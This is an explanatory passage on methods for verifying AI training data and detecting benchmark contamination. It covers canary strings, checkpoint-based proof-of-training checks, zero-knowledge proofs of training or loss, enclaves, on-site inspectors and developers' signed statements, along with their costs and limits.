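An evaluator can use the model itself to catch some omissions. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 can recite the BIG-bench canary string, so if a search of its supposed training data found no copy, the evaluator would have good reason to think some of the data was missing. But this works only for text the model has memorized.

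*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a more thorough check. The developer gives a verifier the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier could repeat the training, but that would take as much computation as the original run, so the paper combines several checks that need less.

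Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a single number. That number determines the model's random starting point and the order of the data. Changing one item changes the whole order, so it is very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

The verifier then looks for signs that the model learned each part of the data when the developer says it did. For an item d, it calculates

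memorization of d = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

This value normally jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d, then declines as the model forgets. If it doesn't jump, the model may never have trained on d. The verifier also looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and repeats the training for suspicious segments to check whether the result is nearly the same model.

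Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and also examined Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. Using 1% of the data, their new checks required 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting any repeated training. For a $100 million training run, that would cost $1.3 million.

The method is better at detecting large false claims about training data than small undisclosed additions. The memorization check can't find data that the developer has added secretly, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. Repeating a segment did reveal additions, the smallest of which was 5% of a segment of about 490 million tokens, or about 25 million tokens. A 60,000-token benchmark is about 400 times smaller. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions can escape their checks.

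Someone who claimed to have removed hazardous documents but trained on them throughout the run would be easier to catch if those documents made up several percent of the data. The check would still not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training, so nobody can fix its order in advance.

This approach also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, code and model parameters. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier would need hardware similar to the developer's to repeat any segments, which would be a serious obstacle for the largest models.

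### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it trained a model on a particular secret corpus, and another to prove that the corpus contains 140 of 500 test questions. The evaluator would have to trust only the cryptography and the software, not the developer or a processor company.

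Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built such a system for small image classifiers and film recommendation models. The developer publishes short codes, called commitments, that prevent it from later changing its data or parameters. It then proves that each training step was correct. Finally, it runs whatever check the auditor requests and proves the result.

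In one trial, the developer's side had to prove that no image in a training set closely resembled a copyrighted one. This cost $108 for 1,020 images, or about 10 cents each. At that price, checking a billion documents would cost over $100 million, though comparing text might cost more or less than comparing images. The system reveals the model's architecture. It also shows the developer what is being checked, so evaluators could use it only for questions they were willing to share.

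Proving the training itself takes far more computation for language models. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an old image model. The GPT-2 model in the experiments by Choi and colleagues took 18,000 steps. Even if each step took no longer to prove than for VGG-11, the whole proof would take about 188 days, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to link a language model to an approved dataset without proving every step. That could satisfy a hospital that wants a model trained on approved records, but someone checking for contamination also needs to know that the developer used no other data.

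Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a result about the finished model rather than its training. The developer commits to the model, an auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and up to 512 tokens of text. The auditor could check the proof in under half a second.

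This could help with public benchmarks, because the methods that look for contamination in token probabilities need figures that few commercial interfaces provide. If each proof covers 512 tokens, one pass through a 60,000-token test would take a little over four hours. The ordering test, which scores the published order and 99 shuffles, would take about 18 days. The result would still have the weaknesses of inferring exposure from a model's behaviour. The developer also sees the auditor's text, so this method doesn't keep a private test secret.

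*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for on-request checks when people will trust only cryptography, and enclaves when they will trust hardware. For systems that must process data continuously, it recommends proofs that cover only a sample of the computations. Enclaves seem much closer to practical use for searching a whole training corpus.

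### Inspectors and signed statements

Evaluators could inspect training data in person without waiting for better cryptography. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already let outsiders examine secret documents in supervised rooms, with screened staff, escorts and temporary accounts. An inspector could search a corpus for reworded test questions, read the matches and judge whether they would have helped the model. The inspector could also ask engineers how the corpus was assembled and examine the training records. These checks guard against searching the wrong data better than a fingerprint supplied by the developer.

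An on-site visit can expose the evaluator's questions to the developer, because the search has to run near the data, usually on the developer's computers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' material and reports only the result. Both sides would have to trust that person's honesty and security, and inspectors who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Visits also take a lot of staff time. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), routine scrutiny will need technical systems that work at a larger scale. But a visit of a few days seems practical for the most capable models, since only a few are released each year.

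Signed statements are the easiest option. METR already uses written answers from developers, and OpenAI has confirmed that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. In a useful statement on contamination, the developer would say which stages of training it searched, including whether it searched reinforcement-learning tasks, how it searched, how many test items it found, and how many copies of each.

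For a private test, the evaluator could give the developer the canary string and a list of the publications behind the questions, but keep the questions private. The developer could then report whether those publications were in the training data, which would help with derivative contamination. The list would reveal the test's subjects.

A signed statement still depends on the developer's honesty and care. A false statement could have legal consequences, and a specific one is easier to disprove than a vague one. For example, the model might recite a document that the developer said it had excluded. Developers can also make honest mistakes, as Anthropic's correction about its ARC-AGI-1 training data showed. The statement should therefore name the people who ran the search, so that an evaluator can question them.
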